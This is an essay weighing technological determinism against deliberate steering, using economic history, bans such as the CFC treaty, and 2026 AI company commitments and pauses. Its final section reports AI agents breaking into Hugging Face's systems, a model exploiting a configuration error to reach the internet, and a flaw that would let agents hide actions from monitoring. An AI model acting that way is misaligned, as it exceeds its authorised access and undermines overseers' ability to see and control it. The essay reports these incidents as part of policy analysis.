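China had faced the same threat earlier, when Britain defeated it in the Opium War of 1839–42, but its Qing dynasty failed to modernise the state. *Best Practices and Elite Belief* (Haym and Motin, 2025) compares China and Japan and argues that threatened states differ in their ability to adopt their rivals' best practices. Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein say Japan was the only non-Western country to industrialise successfully at that time, and credit the government's drive to make Western technical knowledge available in Japanese. Competition therefore explains Japan's need to change better than its success in doing so.

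Dafoe's theory can accommodate China, which lost wars and territory before a revolution ended the dynasty in 1912. But if both adoption and defeat confirm the theory, testing it requires a case that would count against it, such as a state that refused a powerful technology, faced strong rivals and still prospered for generations. The Amish, whom *Water Above the Ocean* offers as proof that people can resist modern incentives, are not such a case, because the United States Army protects them.

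### Whether, when and in what form

Barnett and colleagues treat three claims as one: that a technology will exist, that it will arrive soon after it becomes possible, and that it will take a particular form under particular people's control. The evidence for the first is much better than for the other two. In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, Clancy similarly thinks that choices can have a big effect on the timing, sequence and details of technologies, but that the major kinds will probably arrive eventually.

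Some critics of the Mechanize essay reply that rare events and single people can redirect history. On 26 September 1983 Soviet computers reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. Had he reported an attack, his superiors might have started a nuclear war. But his decision affected whether people would survive to use technology more than which technologies they could discover. The critics' example of printing is more relevant. Chinese printers had movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but their script needed thousands of characters, and the invention changed Europe far more quickly. So even if we know that a technology will arrive, we can't predict its effects from that alone.

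Another reply is that humanity's capacity to act together may change. This is a good objection to the arithmetic about ten countries, which assumes that they decide separately. If each country would refuse if the others did, and could check that they had, the chance that all ten would refuse might be far higher than 3%. Countries find such agreements hard to make, but coincidences between inventors are not evidence about whether countries can make them.

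Drago notices that the essay narrows its claim from technologies in general to those with quick and overwhelming advantages. A determinist can then explain away any exception by saying that the technology's advantage wasn't large enough. He also argues that AI came early because of choices that were not obviously profitable. Google published the transformer design instead of keeping it secret, donors funded OpenAI as a nonprofit, and OpenAI released ChatGPT although most of its staff did not expect it to succeed. These examples are plausible evidence that choices affected when AI arrived, but he doesn't show that rivals wouldn't have done the same a few years later. Drago has a commercial interest as a co-founder of Workshop Labs, which builds AI meant to serve individual users.

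Drago asks why anyone would need to recruit engineers for something inevitable. Barnett and colleagues answer that they can still hasten it. But if so, people have some choice over when technologies arrive. They also have some choice over the order, since, as Drago says, nothing requires tools for attacking computers to come before tools for defending them.

The form automation takes may matter most. The determinist *Water Above the Ocean* compares how Britain's possessions became independent. Britain was probably too small to hold them for ever, but America broke away quickly, Canada and Australia separated slowly and peacefully, and in India hundreds of thousands of people died and millions lost their homes. Barnett himself, in an earlier article that Drago quotes, guessed that human wages had roughly a one in three chance of falling below subsistence level within 20 years. Mechanize answers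 that people could live on government support, investments and charity. Whether they could depends on who owns the machines and who decides on taxes, and the histories of aluminium and the Aztecs can't settle that.

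## Can societies steer or refuse a technology that pays?

A government that dislikes a profitable technology can forbid it or make an alternative more profitable. The theory of directed technical change deals with the second approach. In this theory, prices, market size and policy determine which kinds of invention people pursue, so a government may be able to change what people invent by changing prices.

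### What draws inventors to one problem rather than another

*Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) distinguishes two forces that influence what inventors work on. The price effect draws them towards scarce inputs, because saving something expensive is worth more. The market size effect draws them towards abundant inputs, because more customers can use the result. Which effect is stronger depends on how easily buyers can replace one input with the other.

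Suppose 1,000 bakeries heat their ovens with gas, which costs each £2,000 a year, and 200 use electricity, which costs each £3,000. An inventor has time to improve one kind of oven and expects to cut its energy use by a tenth. That would save £300 a year per electric oven and £200 per gas oven. But there are five times as many gas ovens, so the inventor works on gas, where the total saving is £200,000 a year rather than £60,000.

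A tax on gas redirects research only if enough customers have an alternative to switch to. The government now taxes gas until each gas oven costs £3,500 a year to run. If no bakery changes its oven, the gas improvement is worth £350,000, so the tax has made research on gas ovens more attractive. If 600 bakeries switch to electricity, the gas improvement is worth £140,000 and the electric one £240,000, so the inventor works on electric ovens instead.

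### Cotton, energy and cars

The cleanest evidence comes from a shock that no policymaker planned, which hit British cotton mills during the American Civil War (Hanlon 2014, *Necessity is the Mother of Invention*). In 1860 the mills bought 77% of their cotton from the American South and 17% from India. The Union Navy's blockade then cut off much of the American supply, so the mills had to use more Indian cotton, which was dirty and had small seeds that clung to the fibres. American gins, the machines that remove seeds, tended to cut up the Indian fibres.

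Hanlon studied British patents for 22 kinds of machine used to prepare and spin fibre. Three of these kinds removed seeds and dirt, and their share of the patents rose from 4–6% before the American Civil War to more than 15% during it, then fell back to 6% by 1867. One large manufacturer, Dobson & Barlow, had made no cotton gins before the war and went through four designs in four years. Hanlon roughly estimates that mills wasted about 22% of their Indian cotton in 1862 and 16–18% by 1866–68.

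The price of Indian cotton relative to American cotton behaved as the theory predicts for inputs that buyers can easily substitute for each other. It fell when Indian cotton became more plentiful relative to American cotton, but from late 1862 it recovered to its pre-war level, even though Indian cotton was still plentiful, because the new machines had made Indian cotton more useful. Brazilian and Egyptian cotton also became more plentiful relative to American cotton, but inventors did little to make them more useful, and their relative prices stayed low.

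Some people in the trade expected the South to produce less cotton long after the war, perhaps permanently, so inventors could hope for lasting sales. A government may find it harder to create such expectations. A tax will probably encourage less research than its size suggests if everyone thinks the next government will repeal it.

Energy prices have a smaller effect. *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (Popp, 2002) used American patents in 11 technologies from 1970 to 1994. A 10% rise in energy prices eventually increased energy patents by about 3.5%, with more than half of the effect coming within five years. Doubling the price would therefore increase them by about 28%. Solar patents rose much faster, from 10 in 1972 to 218 in 1975, but government research budgets and other factors were also changing then. Patents for most energy technologies peaked in the late 1970s, although prices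 kept rising until 1981. In *Lessons From Patents* (2003), Popp attributes this to diminishing returns, as each discovery makes the next one harder to find.

Cars allow a better comparison, because fuel taxes differ between countries and firms depend on different markets. In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016) followed 3,412 firms from 1986 to 2005. They used the countries where each firm had patented before 1986 to estimate how much each country's fuel price mattered to it. A 10% higher fuel price was associated with about 10% more patents for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles, and about 6% fewer for combustion engines. Patents for making combustion engines more efficient did not change measurably. That fits the oven example, in which more expensive gas makes each improvement to a gas oven more valuable but can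 also leave fewer gas ovens to improve.

The finding about clean vehicles is less certain than the one about combustion engines. When Aghion and colleagues used fuel taxes instead of fuel prices, they found fewer combustion patents with all three of their statistical methods, but a significant increase in clean patents with only one. They also found no significant effect of research subsidies on clean patents, perhaps because most of that money went to fuel efficiency.

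They also found that firms tend to keep inventing what they have invented before. In their simulation, with fuel prices held at 2005 levels, the stock of knowledge about clean vehicles catches up with that about combustion vehicles only well after 2030. A permanent 40% rise in fuel prices worldwide brings the date forward to 2020. Firms' tendency to repeat themselves lessens the effect of such a policy at first, then adds to it as they gain experience with the new technology. Drago makes a related argument about AI, that companies have good reason to build tools that assist workers while workers have money to spend, but that this market shrinks if automation takes workers' incomes first.

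A policy's wording, as well as its cost to firms, affects what inventors work on. Before 1990, American law required most new coal-fired power stations to install scrubbers that removed 90% of the sulphur dioxide from their smoke. Popp recounts that inventors made scrubbers cheaper to run but no better at removing sulphur, because nobody gained from exceeding 90%. The 1990 Clean Air Act instead gave power companies a limited number of tradable permits to pollute. Scrubber patents then declined, but new scrubbers removed more sulphur because the law had made that profitable.

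### Who made solar panels cheap?

Governments went further with solar panels and created a market for a product that was far too expensive to compete. Bell Laboratories, the American telephone company's research arm, made the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954, and space programmes were the most important customers for years. After the oil crisis of 1973, the United States government paid for research and bought panels in batches, with stricter specifications each time. Japan began to subsidise rooftop panels in 1994. A German law of 2000 guaranteed panel owners about 50 euro cents per kilowatt-hour they supplied for twenty years, more than three times what households then paid for electricity. Chinese companies, many with help from local governments, built factories to supply the Germans, and China later became the largest buyer too.

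According to Our World in Data, the inflation-adjusted price of solar panels fell from $106 per watt in 1976 to $0.38 in 2019.

Gregory Nemet, in *Beyond the Learning Curve* (2006), attributed 43% of the fall in solar panel costs between 1980 and 2001 to larger factories, 30% to more efficient panels and 12% to cheaper silicon. Manufacturing experience explained little of these changes. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, in *Evaluating the Causes of Cost Reduction in Photovoltaic Modules* (2018), studied 1980 to 2012 and found that public and private research together mattered most, with economies of scale nearly as important after 2001. They credited about 60% of the fall to policies that enlarged the market, because larger sales paid for private research and bigger factories. That share is uncertain, because some panels would have been sold without subsidies, for use in satellites, pocket calculators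 and remote telephone masts.

Both design and selection made solar panels cheap. Engineers designed more efficient cells, but governments mostly did not decide what a cheap panel should look like. The United States did back a particular design in 2009, with a $535 million loan guarantee for Solyndra's tube-shaped panels, and the company was bankrupt within two years. The German law paid for electricity from any kind of panel and left manufacturers to compete. Many of them failed, including German ones. Germany had deliberately changed the selection criterion so that panels could succeed long before their electricity was cheaper than coal power. Competition between manufacturers then brought about much of the fall in price.

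Drago cites renewable energy as proof that people can steer technology, and he is right that subsidies sustained it before it could compete. But he overstates its progress when he says renewables produce close to half of electricity. In 2024 they made up close to half of the world's generating capacity but produced only about a third of its electricity, partly because solar panels produce nothing at night.

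Even if solar panels would have become cheap eventually, as a determinist might argue, a delay of twenty or thirty years matters because carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. A better objection is that solar was chosen as an example because it succeeded. Governments also spent heavily on nuclear power, but reactors in the United States and France became more expensive to build as the industry gained experience. Factories make panels by the million and can improve the next batch within months, whereas a reactor takes years to build. Public money may therefore speed up learning only where the technology allows it.

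Germany could also begin without other countries' agreement, although its consumers paid more for electricity for years while people everywhere got cheaper solar panels. A country that wants the whole world to give up a technology usually needs other countries to agree.

### When do bans hold?

Barnett and colleagues expect bans on powerful technologies to fail unless a substitute works about as well for nearly the same price, or the technology's advantage is slow to arrive.

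A country that gives up nuclear power can burn coal or gas instead. Austria finished a reactor and then voted in 1978 never to switch it on. Italy closed its reactors after a referendum in 1987, and Germany closed its last three in 2023. Refusal became less attractive when gas prices soared in 2022. Belgium then kept two reactors open, and in 2025 it repealed its law to phase out nuclear power.

Economics also kept some reactors from being built, though, so not every unbuilt reactor is evidence of a refusal. American power companies cancelled dozens of orders as construction costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had expected. Regulation caused some of the extra cost, so nuclear power was partly restricted and partly unprofitable.

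A society can deliberately steer a technology and still choose badly. When Germany closed nuclear reactors, the coal power that replaced them also did harm that electricity bills didn't reflect. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2019) estimated that air pollution from the coal plants killed about 1,100 more people a year.

Barnett and colleagues regard nuclear weapons as the real test, because no other weapon is comparable. They point out that many countries developed and stockpiled nuclear weapons despite efforts to stop them. But far fewer countries did so than people at the time expected. In 1960, as a presidential candidate, John F. Kennedy warned that 10, 15 or 20 nations might have a nuclear capability by the end of 1964, but only five did. In 1963 he feared that a president in the 1970s might face "15 or 20 or 25 nations" with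 the weapons. More than sixty years later there are nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, and South Korea and Taiwan gave up secret programmes under American pressure.

The record supports Barnett and colleagues on whether the world can forgo a powerful weapon, since it fails to do so if even one country has the bomb. The record counts against them on whether each country must adopt it. They could answer that South Korea, Japan and Germany have a substitute, the United States' promise to defend them. That is a fair point, but it broadens what counts as a substitute, and if a treaty qualifies, governments can create substitutes by negotiation.

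Sweden is a harder case for them. It worked on a nuclear bomb in the 1950s, gave up the idea in the 1960s and stayed outside NATO until 2024, though the Soviet Union lay across the Baltic for much of that time. It remained rich and independent. Swedish governments privately counted on Western help in a war but had no formal guarantee of it. Ukraine fared worse after giving up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s in return for assurances that Russia later broke. Moscow had controlled the launch codes, so Ukraine may not have been able to use the weapons to deter an invasion.

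Barnett and colleagues attribute the absence of human cloning to its slow returns, and add that it became feasible only about a generation ago. Nobody has shown that they have cloned a person, even though there is no binding worldwide ban, only a United Nations declaration from 2005. The United States has no federal law against cloning a baby, but Britain and many other countries forbid it.

In 2016 the Argentine polo player Adolfo Cambiaso won his country's main championship riding six clones of the same mare. Horse breeders, who can sell or race a good horse within a few years, took up cloning, but nobody did so for people. This difference fits the argument about slow advantages, but it also fits the simpler explanation that people think cloning a child is wrong or too dangerous. Dolly the sheep, born in 1996, was the only lamb from 277 attempts, and few parents or doctors would accept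 such odds. Most people who want a child can also have one in other ways. Because there are so many reasons not to clone people, we can learn little from the absence of human cloning about which of them matters.

### A substitute that came after the ban

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were cheap, safe to handle and useful in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases would damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. DuPont, the largest producer, mostly stopped looking for substitutes around 1980, when further regulation seemed unlikely. It started again in 1986, a year after British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

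The Montreal Protocol of 1987 committed industrial countries to halving their use of CFCs, and later amendments required all members to stop. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside, which gave those countries a reason to join. A fund helped poorer members pay for the change. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, and countries have cut production and use of the controlled chemicals by about 99%. The ozone layer is slowly recovering.

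In 1985 many uses of CFCs had no good replacement at an acceptable price, so this was a harder case than it looks today, when refrigerators work well without them. Eugenie Dugoua found in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* that patents and scientific articles on substitutes rose sharply after the agreement. Governments had created a guaranteed market for substitutes, as Germany later did for solar panels. Barnett and colleagues' test gives the right result in hindsight, but someone applying it in 1985 might well have predicted that the ban would fail.

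The same problem affects their argument about energy. Drago points out that fossil fuels had no good substitute for a long time, until people made one. If societies can create substitutes, the lack of one today doesn't prove that a ban will fail. But they can't always do so, and a government that bans something before a replacement exists is taking a risk. HFCs, one group of gases used to replace CFCs, turned out to warm the climate strongly, and in 2016 governments agreed to cut those back as well.

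Verification also helped, because CFCs mix into the atmosphere and monitoring stations can detect them far from the factory. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery.

### Other temptations resisted

In *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, founder of the research group AI Impacts, lists technologies that people could have pursued for gain but restricted or left alone. They include genetically modified food, vaccines against group A streptococcus, gene editing of babies, biological weapons and artificial cooling of the planet. She argues that societies pass up valuable technologies quite often, sometimes without any agreement between countries.

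Scientists briefly delayed genetic engineering, a profitable technology, and changed how people practised it, but they didn't refuse it. In 1974 American biologists asked their colleagues to pause certain experiments that combined DNA from different species, and the following year a conference at Asilomar in California proposed safety rules. The work resumed under those rules, and by 1982 patients could buy insulin made by modified bacteria.

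In 1979 American regulators barred streptococcus from vaccines, after an earlier trial had raised fears that vaccination might cause rheumatic fever. They lifted the rule only in 2005, although the bacterium kills roughly half a million people a year. Most of the victims are in poor countries, so a vaccine would save many lives without making its manufacturer very rich. Grace is right that the world gave up something valuable, but this case is weak evidence that people can resist large profits.

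Biological weapons show how a refusal can go wrong. The United States renounced them in 1969, when it already had nuclear weapons, and most countries later joined a treaty against them. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly built up an enormous programme. Violations were hard to detect because the treaty had no inspectors and a germ-weapons laboratory can look much like a vaccine laboratory. Grace concedes that such weapons may not be very useful, in which case armies gave up little by renouncing them.

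Where steering lasted, those who complied usually had a tolerable alternative, either one that already existed or one that somebody developed for them. They could often detect cheating, as with CFCs and, less reliably, with the large plants that make material for nuclear bombs. Refusal was also easier when it didn't leave a country vulnerable to a rival. The CFC agreement had an unusual advantage because a few companies made most of the chemicals, and some of those companies expected to sell the replacements.

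These patterns are plausible, but the evidence for them is thin. Suppose restrictions held on all four technologies that had good substitutes, but on only one of four that had no good substitutes. If substitutes made no difference and the five successes were spread at random across the eight cases, this split would still occur about one time in fourteen. That calculation also assumes a random sample of cases, but Grace was looking for technologies that people had resisted, and Barnett and colleagues chose bans that had failed.

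The classifications are also debatable. Nuclear weapons can be classified as a failure of restraint because some countries have them, or as a partial success because few do. Nobody knows how much money human cloning would have made. A fairer test would list every technology that somebody seriously proposed to restrict in, say, 1970, record in advance what each was worth and what could replace it, and then check which restrictions were still in force decades later.

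## What decides which AI systems get built: the developers' aims or competition between them?

People set out to build a general artificial intelligence decades before anyone would pay to use one. In 1955 John McCarthy and three colleagues asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a summer workshop at Dartmouth College on how machines could simulate every feature of intelligence. DeepMind's founders wanted to "solve intelligence, then use that to solve everything else", and Google bought the London company in 2014, before it had a product on the market. OpenAI began in 2015 with the idea that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, might really happen. By its own account, it had "no products, no business, and no commercial revenue" in its early days.

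The deliberate-design account explains this beginning well, because no customer had asked for AGI and no firm was losing business for lack of it. It is harder to say whether the founders' aims still determine what these companies build, now that the companies have to satisfy customers and investors and compete with one another.

### A goal that may crowd out others

In *How AI Fails Us*, Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021) argue that the developers' goal has itself done harm. They find two shared commitments in the declared aims of OpenAI, DeepMind and Facebook's AI laboratory, that machines should match and then surpass people, and that they should do so without human help. In practice this also concentrates power, because developers who define success as a machine that needs nobody will put as much money as they can into the machine and involve as few people as possible.

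Siddarth and colleagues argue on economic grounds that human-level performance is about the worst target for AI. Suppose an agency pays a translator £100 for a job that a machine can do equally well for £95. If the agency uses the machine, it saves £5 and the translator loses her fee. A machine that did the job for £5 would at least save £95, and a tool that helped her translate twice as fast might leave both of them better off. Siddarth and colleagues would rather fund tools that help people work together, as Wikipedia does. They also praise DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, because computers already did this better than people and medical researchers can use the results.

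One objection is that companies automate work for profit and would do so without any vision of AGI. Siddarth and colleagues reply that profit doesn't determine what a company optimises. Social media platforms maximise clicks and time spent, which are easy to measure but correlate poorly with things that are harder to measure, such as customer satisfaction. Cryptocurrency firms pursue profit at least as eagerly but do different kinds of harm. This is a fair point about profit, but it doesn't show that the vision of AGI led anyone to count clicks, since a platform whose advertisers pay by the click would count them anyway.

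The claim about crowding out is hard to test for the same reason as the claim about steam cars, since nobody knows what the money would otherwise have bought. Some of it probably came into computer science only because of AGI. Siddarth and colleagues also called the pursuit of AGI unproductive, but customers have since paid heavily for its results. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), revenue at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. It is less clear whether the buyers gain as much as they pay. The same column quotes Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo, who says that companies outside the technology industry have had no financial payoff from AI.

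### From a charity to a trillion-dollar company

OpenAI shows what can happen when a declared goal becomes expensive. OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a non-profit that would work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Donors had committed $1 billion, and the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it over the next few years because they thought progress depended more on good ideas than on big computers.

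In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for safety precautions. It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years. But OpenAI also wrote that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI to have any influence, and that this would take substantial resources.

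By 2019, donations no longer covered OpenAI's costs. It had raised about $137 million in cash and expected to need about $10 billion, mostly for computing power. It set up a for-profit arm under the non-profit's control, with the first investors' returns capped at 100 times their investment, and Microsoft invested $1 billion. OpenAI said it did this for the sake of its mission, which may well be true, but competition explains why the mission had become so expensive. A small laboratory could have kept studying AI with donated money, but it could not have stayed at the cutting edge, because the cost of staying there depended on what Google and others were spending. In 2024, when OpenAI argued for another change of structure, it cited the hundreds of billions of dollars that large companies were investing as a sign of what the mission would require.

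In October 2025, OpenAI turned its profit-making arm into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as profit, and removed the cap on investors' returns. OpenAI said it did this because investors of the size it now needed wanted ordinary shares. One of them, the Japanese company SoftBank, had reserved the right to cut its investment by billions of dollars if the restructuring didn't happen by the end of the year.

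People with no AI business to protect also shaped the plan. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had to accept it, and they changed its terms. They obtained regular meetings with OpenAI and advance notice of some changes. The non-profit received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion, more than people had expected from the first proposals. OpenAI's founders and staff also stood to become very rich, so the wish for money may explain some of what looks like pressure from rivals.

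*OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the company dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured. The word is also missing from the 2015 announcement on OpenAI's website, which now says AI should be as widely distributed "as possible". The copy published at the time in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) says "as is possible safely". These changes are weak evidence, because a company's wording may not reflect how careful it is.

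The promise to assist a rival is better evidence, since keeping it would be costly. The 2025 restructuring left the promise in place. Euronews (2026) reported in April that OpenAI's new principles no longer included it, although the 2018 Charter was still on the company's website in June. The situation it was meant for then arrived, at least in OpenAI's view. In September, according to *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026), OpenAI said that its new model GPT-6 Astra probably marked the onset of AGI, and Anthropic had models of similar strength. OpenAI has not announced that it will stop competing with anyone. Nor did it have to say it was breaking the promise, because the Charter let OpenAI judge which rivals were safety-conscious and how close they were to AGI.

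Competition alone doesn't explain why OpenAI existed. A company that only wanted profit would be unlikely to have started as a charity with AGI as its goal. That goal stayed roughly the same for ten years, but almost everything OpenAI had said about how it would pursue the goal changed, and most of those changes made it easier to raise money and keep up with rivals.

### What researchers praise and who pays them

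Researchers' aims might matter as well as those of a laboratory's founders. Thousands of researchers choose which ideas to try, and their papers give some indication of what they think makes an idea good. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) studied 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They labelled, sentence by sentence, what each paper presented as a virtue. Performance was the most common, and generality, efficiency and novelty also came up often. Only 15% of the papers connected the work to a need in society, and 1% discussed how it might do harm.

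The researchers may have cared about more than their papers show, because people write papers to get past reviewers, who may regard a paragraph about society as padding. Other researchers had also already singled out these papers by citing them. The 100 papers are therefore more reliable evidence of what the field rewarded than of what the researchers wanted. Comparing them with papers that nobody cited would help to separate the two.

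The people rewarding this research have also changed, and more of them now work for companies. Among the papers Birhane and colleagues studied, the share with at least one author from a company rose from 24% to 55% in ten years. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) reports that 21% of new PhDs in AI went to industry in 2004 and almost 70% in 2020. It also reports that companies built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, which uses a broader category of notable models, credits industry with nearly 90% of those that appeared in 2024.

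The gap in money between AI companies and universities has kept growing. Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on computing in 2025 and more than that in the first six months of 2026, according to Wall Street Journal figures quoted in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. The US National Science Foundation, which funds university research in nearly every science, has an annual budget of about $9 billion. A professor whose idea only proves useful in a very large model has to persuade a company to try it. Chips already suit some ideas better than others, and companies narrow the choice further by funding what they expect to need.

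Many ideas pass both filters even though nobody can explain why they work. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, Shazeer (2020) tested small changes to one layer of the transformer. The ordinary layer multiplies its input by a table of learned numbers, sets negative results to zero, and multiplies by a second table. In Shazeer's variants, the layer calculates two products from the same input and uses one to scale the other, number by number. He shrank the tables so that every version needed the same amount of computation. The best variants reduced perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by about 4%. "We offer no explanation as to why these architectures seem to work," he wrote, attributing their success to "divine benevolence". Google used one variant in its PaLM model in 2022, and Meta used the same one in Llama in 2023.

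He had some reason to try these layers, because similar ones had helped in earlier networks. But he had to run the test to find out whether they worked, which makes the variation blind in Campbell's sense. Other companies adopted the result because of its score. The engineers chose that score as their measure, so they could control the basis for selection without understanding the design they selected.

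### Would anyone slow down alone?

The events of 2026 are a better test of the two accounts than mission statements, because several companies said they were worried about what they were building and then had to decide whether to continue.

In February 2026, the AI company Anthropic withdrew a promise in its safety policy to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models. According to the newsletter Memorandum, the company would now consider a pause only if it led the field and saw a material risk of catastrophe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that if Anthropic paused while less careful developers carried on, the world would be no safer and someone else would take the lead.

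Kaplan's argument works only if the careful company makes its rivals safer by staying in the race. Suppose, for illustration, that each year the company has a 0.5% chance of causing a disaster and each of four rivals has a 2% chance, all independent. The chance of at least one disaster is then 1 − 0.995 × 0.98⁴, or 8.2%. If the careful company stops and nothing else changes, the chance falls to 7.8%. For staying to be safer than stopping, the company would have to bring each rival's risk down from 2% to less than about 1.88%.

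In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive describes a "Race to the Top", a deliberate attempt to make employers compete on safety (Amodei, 2026). He asks candidates who join Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says that after a few such messages those companies become much more interested in the practice. Amodei admits that a leading company also speeds up the whole field, which would raise its rivals' risk. Whether the strategy lowers risk overall depends on which effect is larger, and nobody has measured either.

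Anthropic's strategy also rests on a determinist premise. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes a passage from the document that sets out Claude's values, in which Anthropic calls its work a calculated bet because "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have careful developers in front. If several developers reason this way, each helps convince the others that AI is coming regardless.

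In June 2026, Anthropic said it would favour a pause if several well-funded laboratories in several countries stopped on the same terms (Fortune, 2026). Many students took a similar position about giving up TikTok, but their answers could cost them money, whereas Anthropic's offer requires nothing of the company until somebody can arrange a joint pause.

### Pauses, and what they cost

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026, each time after a security incident. In July, AI agents it was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had suspended one stage of training for its newest models for two weeks. In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. *OpenAI resumes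 frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that training restarted on 1 October with internet access blocked, so this pause lasted a month at most. OpenAI had tested the new defences by attacking them with its own agents, and had repaired the flaws they found.

Outsiders could check only some of this. The Straits Times also reports that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI systems, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

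In late September OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which looks like a larger sacrifice. The company said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what it had done. But businesses that give an agent access to their accounts want those qualities, so OpenAI may have been protecting its sales as well as the public. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) dates the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, to 17 November, nearly two months later and just before Anthropic's shares began trading. OpenAI rates it a critical risk in cybersecurity. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), it is also the company's first public model rated "high" for its ability to speed up the development of new AI, and OpenAI expanded its monitoring and tightened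 its filters because of these ratings.

On 29 September, between the two Astra models, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary and has no legal force. It also lacks the trade restrictions and atmospheric monitoring that backed the CFC agreement. A company that signed the accord and ignored it would risk some embarrassment if this became known.

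Anthropic's delay at the end of November is the most interesting case because no accident seems to have caused it, and Amodei said that no incident lay behind the decision. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The company also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei called the six-week delay substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

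techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* gives reasons to be less impressed. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date, nobody outside will see training begin, and Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. The company had already mentioned the delay in October, in the prospectus for its stock market listing, as a risk to investors. It also kept releasing products, including two new models on 9 November. The blogger nevertheless believes that something really was postponed, since a false statement in a prospectus is legally dangerous.

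Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, to $16.8 billion. If it kept growing at that rate and the delay eventually pushed all its sales back by six weeks, its revenue on any given date would be about 16% lower than it would otherwise have been. At the third quarter's level, that is about $2.7 billion a quarter. This is close to the most the delay could cost, because customers can keep buying the existing models and growth will probably slow down.

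Anthropic could afford that for a while. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, and its founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the ordinary votes, so new shareholders can't force them to hurry. It has less freedom in the long run, because it has agreed to pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years and can't cancel most of the contracts. That is $45 billion to $64 billion a year, compared with revenue of $35 billion in the twelve months to September. Anthropic's directors chose to sign these contracts, but they now need sales to keep growing, much as Binswanger says firms that borrow to innovate do.

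### Worn-down promises or real restraint?

One reading of this record is that competition wears down developers' commitments. OpenAI promised to help a careful rival but left the promise out of its later principles. Anthropic promised to pause, then made the pause conditional on being in the lead. In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will slow down further only if the whole industry does, and expects to lose to its rivals unless its models learn to improve their successors. Anthropic also acknowledged in the prospectus that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate them, as CBS News reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Developers may also weaken the commitments they keep. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, but thezvi says in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier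 Essay* that the evaluators aren't getting all of that access, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

The other reading is that companies do give up gains when they can see the harm. OpenAI stopped training and scrapped a release while it was raising money and speed mattered a great deal. Anthropic held back its model Mythos from February to June, and Amodei thinks the company lost a good part of a several-month lead as a result. When the critic Nathan Calvin accused Anthropic of abandoning its principles, Amodei also listed its refusal to sell to companies based in China and its strict filters against biological weapons. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi accepts that Anthropic lost a lot by these choices, but suspects that in several cases other considerations left it little choice.

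Current evidence suggests that developers' aims modestly influence which AI systems get built over short periods, but that competition decides over longer ones. The companies have accepted delays of weeks or a few months. So far, neither has publicly kept a promise that would let a rival pull clearly ahead, and both have loosened promises that might have required them to let that happen.

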